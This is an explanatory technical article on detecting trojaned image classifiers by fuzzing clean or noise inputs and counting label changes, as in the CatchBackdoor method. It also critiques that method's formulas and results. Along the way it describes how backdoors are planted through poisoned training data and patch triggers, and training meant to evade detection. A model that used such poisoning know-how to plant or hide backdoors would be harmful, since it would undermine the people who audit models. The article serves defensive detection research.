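# Detecting trojaned classifiers by fuzzing clean inputs and counting label changes

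## What is a trojaned classifier, and what does it mean to fuzz one?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a handful of traffic signs. A trojaned classifier works normally unless an image carries a particular mark, the trigger, in which case it outputs a label that an attacker chose in advance. Many authors call this a backdoored model. Because the fault doesn't show on ordinary images, researchers have looked for ways to provoke it. One approach, fuzzing, comes from software testing. It involves starting from harmless images, altering them automatically, and seeing which labels the model then gives. *CatchBackdoor* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adds a simple decision rule based on the label-change rate, which is roughly the share of altered images that the model assigns to the same label.

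### From an image to a label

The classifiers here are neural networks. A network takes an image as a list of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers, each made of many neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to get its activation. The network then outputs one number for each class, *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, which users read as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the largest number (argmax *y*ᵢ). The network therefore returns one of its *m* labels for any input, so a digit classifier given random static still outputs a digit.

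A training procedure adjusts the network's weights on a large set of labelled examples to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct labels. Anyone who can add examples to the training set can therefore influence what the network computes.

### Planting a trojan

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label any handwritten digit as 7 when the image has a small bright patch in the bottom right corner. The attacker copies some of the training images, paints the patch onto the copies, labels them all 7 whatever digit they show, and adds them to the training set. The network is then trained more or less as usual. It learns to recognize digits from the clean images and learns from the poisoned copies that the patch overrides the digit. The patch is called the trigger, and 7 is the target label.

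Two quantities describe such an attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is how often the trojaned model assigns the target label to inputs that carry the trigger. Jin and colleagues define it a little more loosely, as the share of examples that the model misclassifies after the attack. The trojan rate is the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned. Jin and colleagues used high trojan rates, between 10% and 70%, for their patch-type attacks, but Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) mention successful attacks at rates as low as 0.005% in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a research program run by the US intelligence community.

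The attack just described sends every class to a single label, so it is called all-to-one. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that brought trojans to image classifiers, used different mappings. Its experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, used either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the corner as the trigger. The "single target" attack made the classifier read only one digit as one other digit, and the experiments covered all 90 such pairs. In the all-to-all attack, the trigger made the classifier read each digit as the next one up, so a marked 3 became a 4. The classifier then doesn't send marked images to any single label, which is a problem for tests that look for one.

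A trigger's effect can also depend on the image it is attached to. Reese and colleagues built models in which the patch worked only on images of one class. They did this by also putting the patch on training images of other classes and leaving those images correctly labeled. In clean-label attacks, the attacker hides the poison further by leaving every label correct and manipulating only the images, so a person checking each training example would see nothing out of place.

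### Why good test results prove so little

The usual way to check a classifier is to measure its accuracy on images that were not used in training. This check is nearly useless against a trojan because the attacker changes the network's behavior only on inputs that contain the trigger, and an ordinary test set contains none. In the MNIST experiment, Gu and colleagues verified that the corner was dark in every unmodified image, so no clean test image could set off the hidden behavior.

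Their measurements support this. Across the 90 single-target attacks, the error on clean images was at most 0.17% higher than an honestly trained network's, and for some attacks it was slightly lower. The network failed to give marked images the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. The all-to-all model had a slightly lower average error on clean digits than the honest one (0.48% against 0.50%), while giving more than 99% of marked digits the wrong label the attacker intended.

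The results on traffic signs were less clear-cut. With a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, the trojaned network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, against 90.0% for the baseline, and misclassified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labeled a photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. With a bomb-shaped trigger, clean accuracy fell further, to 87.1%. However, a user with no honestly trained version of the model for comparison has little reason to read a three-point shortfall as sabotage, because networks fall short of expectations for many ordinary reasons.

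### Fuzzing ordinary programs

If clean inputs will not expose the trojan, a tester has to generate other ones. Fuzzing is the standard way to do this for software. According to *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025), its original purpose was to crash UNIX utilities by feeding them random data. Current fuzzers start with a few valid inputs, called seeds, and make small random changes to them, called mutations. The fuzzer runs the program on each mutated input and records which parts of the code execute. It uses this record as feedback, adding an input to the seeds if it reaches code that no earlier input reached, and then repeats the process.

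Feedback matters because some code runs only under conditions that random guessing will almost never satisfy. If a piece of code runs only when four bytes of the input equal one particular value, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Recent fuzzers split such a comparison into single bytes, each with 256 possible values, so they can detect progress when one byte is right.

The last part of a fuzzer is its oracle, the rule for deciding that a run went wrong. For most fuzzers the oracle is a crash, which is easy to detect and hard to dispute. But this oracle doesn't detect backdoors. Kokkonis and colleagues illustrate this with sudo, the Unix command that lets a user run programs with another user's privileges. An attacker adds two lines of code that accept the password "let_me_in" from anybody. When a fuzzer happens to try this password, the program accepts it and runs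 the requested command as coded, so there is no crash.

Their tool, ROSA, compares runs of the program instead of looking for crashes. It first fuzzes the program briefly (for one minute, in the main experiments) to collect examples of normal behavior. In the second, longer phase, it matches each new input with the stored example that took the most similar route through the code, and compares the two runs' requests to the operating system. Wrong passwords should all lead to similar requests, so if one opens a shell, ROSA reports it for a human to inspect.

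Kokkonis and colleagues tried this on 17 backdoors, seven of them authentic and ten that a researcher not involved in developing the tool had inserted for the test. ROSA found each backdoor in at least some of its eight-hour runs, after an hour and a half on average, and left about seven suspicious inputs per run for a person to check. In 24 of 180 runs, ROSA missed the backdoor because the fuzzer never produced an input that triggered it. The oracle recognized the backdoor whenever the fuzzer did produce such an input. With generic seeds, all ten runs missed one router backdoor, but seven of ten found it when the seeds targeted the part of the program that reads web addresses. The benchmark leaves out the backdoor in the xz compression library, whose trigger needs a valid cryptographic signature that no fuzzer could guess in reasonable time.

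A test of this kind can therefore fail either in searching for the trigger or in recognizing its effect. Recognizing the effect is much harder for classifiers than it was for ROSA, because an unexpected root shell is plainly suspicious, whereas every output of a classifier is one of its permitted labels.

### Fuzzing a neural network

Adapting fuzzing to neural networks meant replacing nearly every part of the method, starting with code coverage. As Odena and Goodfellow (2018) explain in *TensorFuzz*, a network is essentially a sequence of matrix multiplications, so the computer runs much the same lines of code whatever the image. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the networks they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons. They therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of inputs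 pushes above some activation threshold. Odena and Goodfellow considered this too easy to satisfy, and instead counted an input as new if its pattern of activations was far enough from every pattern already seen.

Mutations also had to be chosen carefully, because flipping random bits of an image usually produces a meaningless image, and a wrong label on such an image is not a defect. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) used only changes after which a person would still recognize the same object. It applied shifts, rotations and similar distortions at most once per image, and kept changes in brightness, contrast, blur or noise within set limits.

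A fuzzer also needs an oracle to decide when an output is wrong. DeepXplore ran several networks built for the same task and treated disagreement among them as a sign of error, which requires the tester to find several such networks. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) needed only one. It compared the network's predictions before and after a barely visible change to the image and counted a changed label as an error, on the grounds that at least one of the two answers must be wrong. To find such changes quickly, it followed the gradient, which indicates how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's outputs. Each step lowered the score of the current label, raised the scores of the runners-up and activated selected neurons. Guo, Jiang and colleagues looked through all 366 altered images it produced and found none whose content had changed.

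DLFuzz is the closest of these early tools to the trojan test. Its experiments used six standard pre-trained networks, whose labels changed readily. Small, well-aimed alterations can mislead even networks that nobody sabotaged, a weakness known as adversarial examples, which Gu and colleagues describe as bugs. A changed label alone is therefore poor evidence of a trojan. The trojan test also has to consider which labels the images change to, because many different images ending up at the same label might distinguish a trojan.

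Later neural-network fuzzers include DeepSmartFuzzer, which plans its mutations by tree search, and TestRNN, which tests networks that process sequences. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) surveys many of them. Most are designed to increase coverage or find more errors in general. When Jin and colleagues tried coverage measures on trojaned models, none worked, because overall neuron activity looked almost the same with and without the trigger.

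### What the auditor has to work with

The person testing a model for trojans typically did not train it. Training is expensive, so many users download a finished network from a public collection, or buy one, and adapt it to their own task. Reese and colleagues say their program, TrojAI, concentrated on inspecting models after training because the buyer often cannot see the training data.

Such an auditor has the model file with all its weights. Testers call this white-box access, and it lets the auditor read every activation and compute gradients. With black-box access, such as to a model behind a web service, the auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs. The fuzzing test that Jin and colleagues describe needs white-box access. It also uses a small number of clean examples, although random noise can replace them. The auditor does not have the training data and does not know whether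 the model has a trigger, what the trigger would look like, or which label it would lead to.

The last of these unknowns deserves attention. According to Reese and colleagues, hidden triggers had not yet been found in the wild by January 2026, and detection research relies on models that researchers trojaned themselves. About half of the 19,264 models TrojAI produced for its tests had trojans. The share among models an auditor downloads is probably far smaller, so a test that often flags clean models could be worse than it appears in the laboratory.

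The auditor starts with benign seeds, either clean images or random noise, and uses the model's weights to alter each one step by step to try to imitate the unknown trigger's effect inside the network. The auditor then runs the altered images through the model and checks whether its predictions concentrate on one label.

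## What does the label-change rate count?

A test for whether predictions concentrate on one label needs a metric that is high for trojaned models and low for clean ones. The obvious candidate was coverage, the usual measure of how much of a network a fuzzer's inputs have exercised.

### Why coverage was not enough

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, refined plain neuron coverage with criteria based on the range of values that each neuron takes on the training data. For *k*-multisection coverage, the tester divides each neuron's range into *k* equal sections and counts how many sections at least one input reaches:

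coverage = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (*k* × number of neurons)

With 1,000 neurons and ten sections each, inputs that reach 6,200 of the 10,000 sections score 62%. Two other criteria measure values outside the training range. Neuron boundary coverage is the share of upper and lower limits that at least one input crosses, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper limits. Top-*k* coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one input. Ma and colleagues reported that their criteria could be used to distinguish ordinary test images from adversarial examples made with four attack algorithms, so it was reasonable to hope that the criteria would also detect trojans.

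They didn't. The coverage measures that failed for Jin and colleagues in the 2021 preprint of CatchBackdoor were six criteria of this family.

A later, independent experiment gave a more mixed result. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) trojaned a digit classifier by putting a white square on 600 of its 60,000 training images, with 7 as the target label. They then took sets of 1,000 clean test images and replaced up to a tenth of each set with images with the square. Plain neuron coverage stayed about the same or fell at every threshold they used. But *k*-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage rose, as did top-*k* coverage in one of its two settings.

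Usman and colleagues rescaled each criterion to its own largest change, so their charts don't show how large these rises were. Their underlying counts suggest that the rises came from very few neurons. In the clean sets, no neuron passed its training limits on more than about one image. With 100 triggered images in the set, at least one neuron passed its limits on about 65 images, but the average over all the limits was only 0.03 images.

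Adding triggered images can therefore raise coverage under some criteria, contrary to what the preprint's result suggests, but this is of little use to an auditor, who has no images with the real trigger. Coverage under the same criteria also rose when Usman and colleagues added adversarial examples instead, so a rise would not specifically indicate a trojan.

### The formula

Jin and colleagues based their decision rule on the model's output labels instead. Their formula for the label-change rate (LCR) is equation 11 in the 2021 preprint and equation 5 in the version published in 2024 at ECCV, a computer-vision conference. The tester makes *N* test inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, runs each through the model *F*, and counts how many receive a particular label *c*:

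LCR = (number of test inputs with *F*(*x*ᵢ) = *c*) / *N*

The formula doesn't specify which label *c* is, but the accompanying text describes it as the one that appears most often. The LCR is then the largest share of test inputs assigned to any single label. If this share is more than 50%, Jin and colleagues treat the label as the attacker's target and the model as very likely trojaned. They use this threshold for every dataset.

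The LCR measures label changes on inputs that the tester made without knowing the trigger, so it differs from the attack success rate. A trojan that works almost every time can still produce a low LCR if the fuzzing fails to imitate the trigger.

### Where the description departs from the formula

The name "label-change rate" suggests the flip rate, the share of seeds whose label changes at all, and much of the prose in CatchBackdoor fits that quantity better than the formula does. The published version says the LCR "counts the label change", and later takes a higher LCR as evidence that its test inputs cause more label changes than those of rival tools. Its overview diagram shows the tester feeding the benign seeds into the model along with the test inputs, as a before-and-after comparison would require, but the formula does not use the seeds' labels. The preprint's prose also describes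 the LCR as counting any changed prediction.

The name also had an earlier meaning. Wang and colleagues used it in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (2018) for a test that alters the model instead of the input, running one image through many slightly damaged copies of a network. *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness* (2019) gives the rate as the share of damaged copies whose label for the image differs from the original network's. Any different label counts, so this is a true flip rate. Wang and colleagues found that adversarial images had much higher rates than normal ones at every level of damage they tried. A reader who knows the term from that work could easily misread CatchBackdoor's results.

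It is not certain which quantity Jin and colleagues computed in each experiment, but one of their case studies supports the LCR formula. They fuzzed a clean digit classifier and two trojaned ones whose target label was 0, and plotted the share of predictions that went to each label. The clean model's predictions stayed fairly evenly spread, while most of the trojaned models' predictions changed to 0, and the LCR formula measures this difference.

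Another experiment is hard to reconcile with the formula. Jin and colleagues downloaded 100 age classifiers and 100 gender classifiers from a public collection and reported that most of them had a low LCR, with the suspicious ones above 50%. But a gender classifier normally has two labels, and the more common one always receives at least half of the inputs, so by the formula no two-label model could have scored below 50%. The reported scores may be flip rates, or they may count only the seeds that moved to the most common label from another label.

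The formula is still the better guide to the decision rule, because the rule has to identify a single target label, which a flip rate doesn't do. The published percentages need to be read more cautiously.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor tests two digit classifiers with 500 seeds each, 50 per digit, and both models label every seed correctly before fuzzing.

In the clean model, the fuzzing changes 480 of the 500 predictions, so the flip rate is 96%. The new labels are scattered, and no digit receives more than 60 test inputs, so the LCR is 60/500, or 12%. The LCR is unlikely to go much lower. An even split would give each digit 50 inputs, and in 500 labels drawn at random, the most common digit would typically appear about 60 times.

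The trojaned model labels 410 of the 500 test inputs as 9, so the LCR is 82%. Fifty of these may have come from seeds that already showed a 9. They count toward the LCR even though their label has not changed. If the auditor excludes them, the rate falls to 360 out of 450, or 80%.

| | Clean model | Trojaned model |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 96% | 72% to 90% |
| LCR by the formula | 12% | 82% |
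| Share moving to the commonest label, without seeds that began there | at most 13% | 80% |

The trojaned model's flip rate is a range because the example doesn't specify what happened to the 90 test inputs that did not become 9s. Between 360 and 450 predictions changed, depending on how many of those inputs kept their original labels. Either way, the flip rate is lower than the clean model's, so an auditor who relied on it would find the clean model more suspicious.

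This can happen in practice because a strong enough alteration will change most predictions of almost any model. The flip rate therefore depends heavily on how much the tester alters the images. The LCR is less affected, since an alteration that merely confuses the model may send different images to different labels. With an all-to-all attack, however, the flip rate can approach 100% while the LCR stays near 10%.

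Leaving out the seeds that began as 9s makes little difference for the trojaned model in the example, because 80% and 82% lead to the same verdict. It matters more when there are few classes or the seeds are unevenly distributed.

### Classes, seeds and the 50% threshold

Let *s* be the share of seeds that the model already assigns to some label before the fuzzing, and assume that they all stay there. If the fuzzing moves a share *r* of the other seeds to the same label, then

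LCR = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

In the example, *s* is 10% and *r* is 80%, so the LCR is 82%. For the LCR to reach 50%, the fuzzing has to move 44% of the other seeds to the label if there are ten equally represented classes, or 25% if there are three.

With two classes and balanced seeds, *s* is already 50%, so the rate can reach the threshold even if fuzzing changes no labels. A two-class model avoids exceeding the threshold only if the inputs split exactly evenly between the two labels. If a clean model assigned 500 test inputs to the two labels at random with equal probability, an exact tie would occur less than 4% of the time, and the test would wrongly flag the model more than 96% of the time. A 50% threshold therefore cannot separate clean from trojaned two-class models. A tester could raise the threshold, or count only the seeds that move to the label from the other class.

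The 50% threshold is harder to reach when a classifier has many classes. With 1,000 labels, an even spread would put 0.1% of the test inputs in each. A label that received 30% of them would have 300 times its even share and would surely deserve a closer look, but the model would pass. Jin and colleagues ran their main experiments on three datasets of ten classes each: handwritten digits, small photographs of animals and vehicles, and animal pictures from ImageNet. The separation they found at 50% is therefore evidence about ten-class models, and there is no particular reason to expect the same value to suit a model with two labels or a thousand.

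The balance of the seeds matters for the same reason. Jin and colleagues assume that the tester has at least one clean input for each label, but they don't require equal numbers. Suppose 200 of the 500 seeds in the digit example show a 9. The LCR then reaches 50% if the fuzzing changes the labels of only 50 of the other 300 seeds, or 17%, to 9. If 251 seeds show a 9, a clean model fails the test even if the fuzzing changes no labels.

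Random noise makes the balance harder to control, because a noise image starts with whatever label the model gives it. A clean model might well assign most noise images to one class, and its LCR could then be above 50% before the auditor alters any of them. The auditor can check by first running the unaltered seeds through the model and recording the distribution of labels. A rise from 10% to 82% is much stronger evidence than a rise from 75% to 82%, though the formula gives 82% for both.

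### How precise is the figure?

An LCR also depends on which seeds the auditor happened to use. If the seeds are a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

For 500 test inputs and a share near 50%, this margin is about 4.4 percentage points either way. An auditor who measures 53% therefore can't be confident that the figure would stay above the threshold with a different set of 500 inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the margin shrinks to 3.1 points. The margin matters much less when the result is far from the threshold, as with the 82% in the example, which has a margin of 3.4 points.

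The sample can be small in practice because CatchBackdoor makes only one test input from each seed. Jin and colleagues assume the auditor has at least one clean image per label, which for a digit classifier could mean only ten test inputs. For a label-change rate near 50%, the margin of error would then be roughly 30 points either way, too wide to be useful. The auditor can generate as many noise seeds as needed, but these bring back the problem of uneven starting labels.

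The margin of error covers only the choice of seeds for one model, not differences between models. Two clean classifiers trained on the same images from different random starting weights may respond to fuzzing quite differently, and running 50,000 seeds through one would reveal nothing about the other. To estimate how often the test wrongly flags clean models, a researcher has to test many of them, because the number of models limits the precision of the estimate. Jin and colleagues compared 50 clean models with 50 trojaned ones. Even if a test flags none of the 50 clean models in such a comparison, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%, however many inputs the researcher ran through each model.

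## How is a clean input turned into a test input?

To turn a benign seed into a test input, a tester using CatchBackdoor first looks for a small group of neurons that might carry the trojan's effect, and then works out how to change the seed's pixels so as to excite those neurons. In outline, Jin and colleagues have the tester do the following for each seed:

1. Run the seed through the model, rank the neurons in each layer by their influence on the loss, and link the top few into a "benign path".
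2. Alter the seed to increase the influence of the neurons on the path, rank the neurons again, and record the new path. Repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, *S*.
3. Count how often each neuron appears in the recorded paths, and link the most frequent ones into a "critical trojan path".
4. Calculate which pixel changes would excite the critical trojan path, add half of that change to the original seed, and keep the result as the test input.

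Once every seed has a test input, the tester runs all of them through the model and computes the label-change rate.

### Ranking the neurons

Jin and colleagues measure a neuron's influence by its neuron contribution, the derivative of the loss *L* with respect to the neuron's activation φ:

contribution = ∂*L* / ∂φ

If a neuron's contribution is 2, raising its activation by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. In a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the image, each filter counts as one neuron, and φ is the average of the values it produces. In a fully connected layer, where each neuron receives every output of the previous layer, φ is a single number.

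A higher loss means a worse prediction, so exciting a neuron with a positive contribution pushes the prediction away from the correct label, while exciting one with a negative contribution pushes it toward that label. A noise seed has no correct label, so the tester presumably uses the label the model gives it.

The tester keeps the *k* neurons with the highest contributions in each layer. The value of *k* is set separately for convolutional layers (*k*₁) and fully connected layers (*k*₂), and both are normally 3. A neural path consists of these neurons and the connections between them. In an ordinary network, each neuron takes input from all the neurons or filters in the previous layer, so the connections don't exclude any combination of neurons, and the path is in practice a list of neurons.

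It is unclear whether "highest" takes the sign into account. Suppose five neurons in a layer have contributions of 0.8, −1.5, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and *k* = 3. The formula has no absolute-value signs, so following it literally selects the neurons with 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Ranking by magnitude would instead select those with −1.5, 0.8 and 0.6.

An example in the supplement to the 2024 version suggests that neurons are ranked by the size of their contribution, ignoring its sign. The example uses LeNet-5, a small digit classifier with two convolutional layers of 6 and 16 filters, followed by fully connected layers of 120, 84 and 10 neurons. For a clean image of a 2, Jin and colleagues give the top neuron of each layer as 4, 4, 7, 14, 32, 76 and 2. (This network has seven layers if you count the pooling layers, which shrink the filters' outputs.) The last number is the output neuron for the label 2.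 Raising that output lowers the loss, so the neuron's contribution is negative and a ranking by signed value would put it last. A ranking by size would put it first, but so would a ranking by activation, and Jin and colleagues may just have ended the list with the predicted label.

The same example conflicts with another part of the description. Jin and colleagues say that the benign path excludes the fully connected layers, to keep the paths of different seeds diverse, and that these layers are used only during fuzzing. But neurons 32 and 76 in the example must belong to fully connected layers, because no convolutional layer in this network has more than 16 filters.

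### Altering the seed

In each round of fuzzing, the tester changes the image so as to maximize the contributions of the neurons on the path. Jin and colleagues state this goal, but neither their text nor their pseudocode gives a rule for changing the pixels. An obvious candidate is to move a small step in the direction that raises the contributions fastest:

new image = old image + η × ∂(sum of the contributions on the path) / ∂(pixels)

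where η is a small number that sets the step size. A contribution is already a derivative, so this rule requires second derivatives. Standard software can compute them, at some cost in time. A tester could instead raise the neurons' activations, which takes only first derivatives and resembles what DLFuzz did. The two rules needn't produce the same image, because a neuron can be very active and have hardly any influence on the loss.

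The tester records the top neurons after each change. The main text describes a convergence check, in which the tester continues for fewer than *S* additional rounds and sees whether the path still consists of the same neurons. The pseudocode has no such check and always runs all *S* rounds. Jin and colleagues also do not explain what to do with a seed whose path keeps changing. They assume that the path will eventually settle, which needs separate evidence.

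### Choosing the critical trojan path

The recorded paths differ somewhat from round to round, so the tester counts how often each neuron appears. If neuron 12 of some layer appears in 28 of 30 paths, neuron 40 in 25, neuron 7 in 19 and neuron 33 in 12, then with *k* = 3 the critical trojan path contains neurons 12, 40 and 7.

Counting makes the result less sensitive to a neuron that ranks highly in one round by chance. But if every round counts equally, the result can favor neurons that belong to the seed's own label, because the early rounds record those. For example, if *k* = 1 and the top neuron of a layer changes in round 20 and then stays the same, the old neuron appears in 19 of the 30 paths and the new one in 11. The tester therefore keeps the old neuron, even though the new one ranks first when the fuzzing ends. A larger *k* reduces this problem because the tester can keep both.

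The procedure produces a "critical trojan path" for any model, even a clean one. In a clean model, the path is just a set of neurons that the fuzzing often ranked highly. The tester can't tell the two cases apart until the label count.

### From neurons back to pixels

The tester now needs an image that excites the chosen neurons. Jin and colleagues compute a "reversed trigger" *t*, so named because the tester reverse-engineers it from the network, and add it to the seed *x*:

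*t* = ∂Ψ(*x*) / ∂*x*

test input = min(max(μ × *t* + *x*, 0), 255)

Here Ψ is the critical trojan path and μ is a weight between 0 and 1, usually 0.5. The minimum and maximum keep each pixel between 0 (black) and 255 (full brightness). With μ at 0.5, a pixel of 100 whose entry in *t* is 60 becomes 130. A pixel of 240 with an entry of 80 would become 280, so the tester clips it to 255. A pixel of 10 with an entry of −50 would become −15, so the tester raises it to 0.

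By this formula, the tester adds the trigger to the original seed and discards the images from the fuzzing rounds. Those rounds only determine which neurons to excite. Each seed gets its own trigger, whereas a real trigger such as a patch is usually the same for every image. The seed's trigger can also cover the whole image, so the tester doesn't have to guess how large the attacker's trigger is. Many rival tests depend on the attacker's trigger being small.

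The first equation is incomplete, however. Ψ is a set of neurons, and Jin and colleagues do not define a number to represent it that could be differentiated with respect to the pixels. The simplest choice would be the sum of the activations. For an image of three pixels and a path of two neurons with activations φ₁ = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ and φ₂ = *x*₂ + 3*x*₃, the sum is 2*x*₁ + 3*x*₃, so *t* = (2, 0, 3). The tester would brighten the first and third pixels and leave the second unchanged, because its effects on the two neurons cancel in the sum.

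The text fits other choices equally well. The tester could sum the contributions instead of the activations, or give more weight to layers near the output, where activations may be much larger or smaller than in early layers. Each choice would produce a different trigger and possibly a different label.

The size of *t* is also a problem. In the three-pixel example, half of *t* changes the pixels by 1, 0 and 1.5 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little to see and would rarely change a label. Jin and colleagues describe μ as controlling the transparency of the change, as if *t* were an image with brightness values in the normal range. To get such an image, they must have rescaled the derivative or added up many small steps. The supplement partly supports the second possibility, because it describes the trigger as emerging gradually over the rounds. It also mentions a binary search for triggers,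 but the formula contains nothing to search for.

The noise seeds raise a similar doubt. In the supplement's example, Jin and colleagues draw them from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On a scale of 0 to 255, a seed image drawn this way would be almost entirely black, and about half of its values would be below zero. The program probably used rescaled pixels, and if so, its clipping limits were not 0 and 255.

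### One digit, round by round

The supplement gives an example of one digit fed to a trojaned LeNet-5 whose target label is 9. The model initially classifies the digit correctly as 0. The path first changes in round 8, but the model still classifies the image as 0. After 30 rounds, the model classifies it as 9.

In this case, the neurons changed before the label did. In round 8, the path already showed that the image was affecting the network differently, although the labels alone would have shown no progress. A conventional fuzzer can detect partial progress in the same way by checking a comparison byte by byte.

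The example can't show that fuzzing found the trojan, because fuzzing can also change a clean model's label from 0 to another digit. If the other nine digits were equally likely, the new label would be 9 one time in nine.

Jin and colleagues' second example starts from noise. The trojaned model, again with target label 9, classified the noise image as a 2, but the image's path had little in common with that of a real 2. Its top neurons were 4, 4, 0, 116, 52 and 2. The real digit's path has seven numbers, so one layer is evidently missing from this printed list. The fuzzing again ran for 30 rounds. In a separate measurement on LeNet-5, the overlap between the fuzzed paths and the trojan's own path levelled off only after round 35, so 30 rounds may be slightly too few for some seeds.

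### What changed between the versions

The method's description changed considerably. According to the preprint's version history, Jin and colleagues posted it in December 2021, withdrew it in February 2023, and posted a new version in July 2024 with a different title and author list.

In 2021, they selected neurons by activation as well as by contribution. The 2024 definition of a path mentions only contribution, although the tester still records each neuron's "activated frequency" in the counting step. The two criteria differ, so a neuron with an activation of 8 and a contribution of 0.001 would rank near the top by activation and near the bottom by contribution.

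Jin and colleagues use the terms "activation" and "contribution" loosely, as an experiment reported in both versions shows. They trained trojaned models in two ways to test whether an attacker who knew the method could evade it. In the 2021 text, the first kind of training evened out the neurons' *activations* within a layer, and the second made the activations on triggered images resemble those on clean ones. In the 2024 formulas, both kinds of training act on the neurons' *contributions*. Yet for the five networks that the two versions share, 19 of the 20 reported attack success rates and label-change rates are identical to the decimal. Jin and colleagues very likely ran the experiment once and described it in two ways, so the more precise wording of 2024 may not describe what the program computed.

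Reading CatchBackdoor's code would settle most of these questions, but the code does not appear to be public. A researcher who rebuilt the test from the published description would have to choose the update rule, the quantity to differentiate and the scale of the trigger. If the new test gave different label-change rates, it would be hard to tell whether the original results had failed to replicate or the new program implemented a different method.

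### How many neurons to follow

The settings *k*₁ and *k*₂ determine how much of the network the tester tries to control. VGG19, a much larger image classifier, has 16 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. It has more than 13,000 neurons, not counting pooling layers, and the tester follows 57 of them with *k* = 3 and 19 with *k* = 1.

Jin and colleagues varied both settings on trojaned VGG19 models, using 500 test inputs per measurement and a trojan rate of 10%. Larger values generally raised the label-change rate, and in most cases the rate was above 50% at every setting. The exception was adversarial backdoor embedding, an attack that trains the network to represent triggered and clean images similarly. For this attack, following one neuron per layer did not produce a high rate, but with both settings at 3 the rate exceeded 65%. Jin and colleagues conclude that several neurons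 jointly produce the trojan's effect. This is plausible, because an effect that can't be detected in any single neuron has to be spread over many.

The 2021 text adds that *k*₂ had a larger effect than *k*₁. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the fully connected layers being close to the output, where features are more directly useful for choosing a label. They also warn against very large values, which take more time and bring in neurons unrelated to the trojan.

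This comparison included only trojaned models, so it gives limited evidence about the best setting. Controlling more neurons gives the tester more power over the prediction, which might also push more of a clean model's inputs to one label. If it raised the clean models' rates as much as the trojaned models' rates, the two groups would be no easier to tell apart. To choose *k*, a tester therefore has to measure clean models at each setting as well.

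### Running time

Jin and colleagues measured how long it took to make 100 test inputs. They set *k*₁ and *k*₂ to 1 in the 2021 version. In the 2024 version, they set both to 3, ran each measurement three times, and reported the fastest time.

| Network | Weights | Seconds, 2021 (*k* = 1) | Seconds, 2024 (*k* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 7,206 | 100 | 172 |
| LeNet-4 | 69,362 | 115 | 179 |
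| LeNet-5 | 107,786 | 115 | 205 |
| AlexNet | 87.7 million | 460 | 716 |
| ResNet-20 | 273,066 | 850 | 794 |
| VGG16 | 134.3 million | 6,620 | 874 |
| VGG19 | 139.6 million | 7,960 | 940 |

In the four cases with the smallest times in the 2021 column, following three neurons per layer took longer than following one, as expected. But for the two VGG networks, following three took about an eighth of the time.

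A faster computer probably doesn't explain the speedup, because the time for ABS, a rival test that stimulates individual neurons, rose slightly between the two versions, from 810 to 864 seconds on VGG19. Jin and colleagues must have changed the program, the images or the way they measured. The 2024 supplement mentions efficient methods for storing and sorting neurons, which may account for some of the speedup, but it doesn't compare the new times with the old ones.

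The number of layers may also affect the time more than the number of weights does. In 2021, ResNet-20 took almost twice as long as AlexNet, although it has about 1/320 as many weights. ResNet-20 has 20 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight, and more layers would make sense as a cause because the procedure ranks neurons layer by layer.

Jin and colleagues give the total complexity as O(*N*), meaning that the time grows in proportion to the number of seeds *N*. This is correct for a given network and a given number of rounds *S*, but the time also depends on both. Each round requires at least one pass through the whole network, so doubling *S* should roughly double the fuzzing time. The number of labels has little effect, unlike in tests that search for a trigger separately for each label.

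At the 2024 version's speed, an auditor could make 500 test inputs for a VGG16 model in about 73 minutes, compared with more than nine hours at the 2021 version's speed. At the slower speed, checking ten downloaded models would occupy the same computer for almost four days.

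## Why should different inputs end at the same label?

No step of CatchBackdoor's fuzzing steers a seed toward a particular label. Raising the loss pushes the seed away from its correct label, but in a ten-class model it could then end at any of the other nine. Jin and colleagues nevertheless assume that most seeds will end at the same label, at least for attacks with one trigger and one target label. Their threat model covers only attacks of this kind.

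### The convergence proposition

The assumption came from an observation about real triggers. In the 2021 preprint, Jin and colleagues examined a trojaned four-layer network that labeled any photograph containing a reversed λ as a tabby cat. Clean images with different labels activated different neural paths, but with the trigger added they all activated similar ones. Putting only part of the trigger on pictures of huskies moved the path partway toward the trojan's, and adding more moved it closer until the label changed.

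This suggests that a search could approach the trojan gradually. But Jin and colleagues used the real trigger as a guide, and an auditor doesn't have it, so we need a separate reason to think that fuzzing also leads to the trojan.

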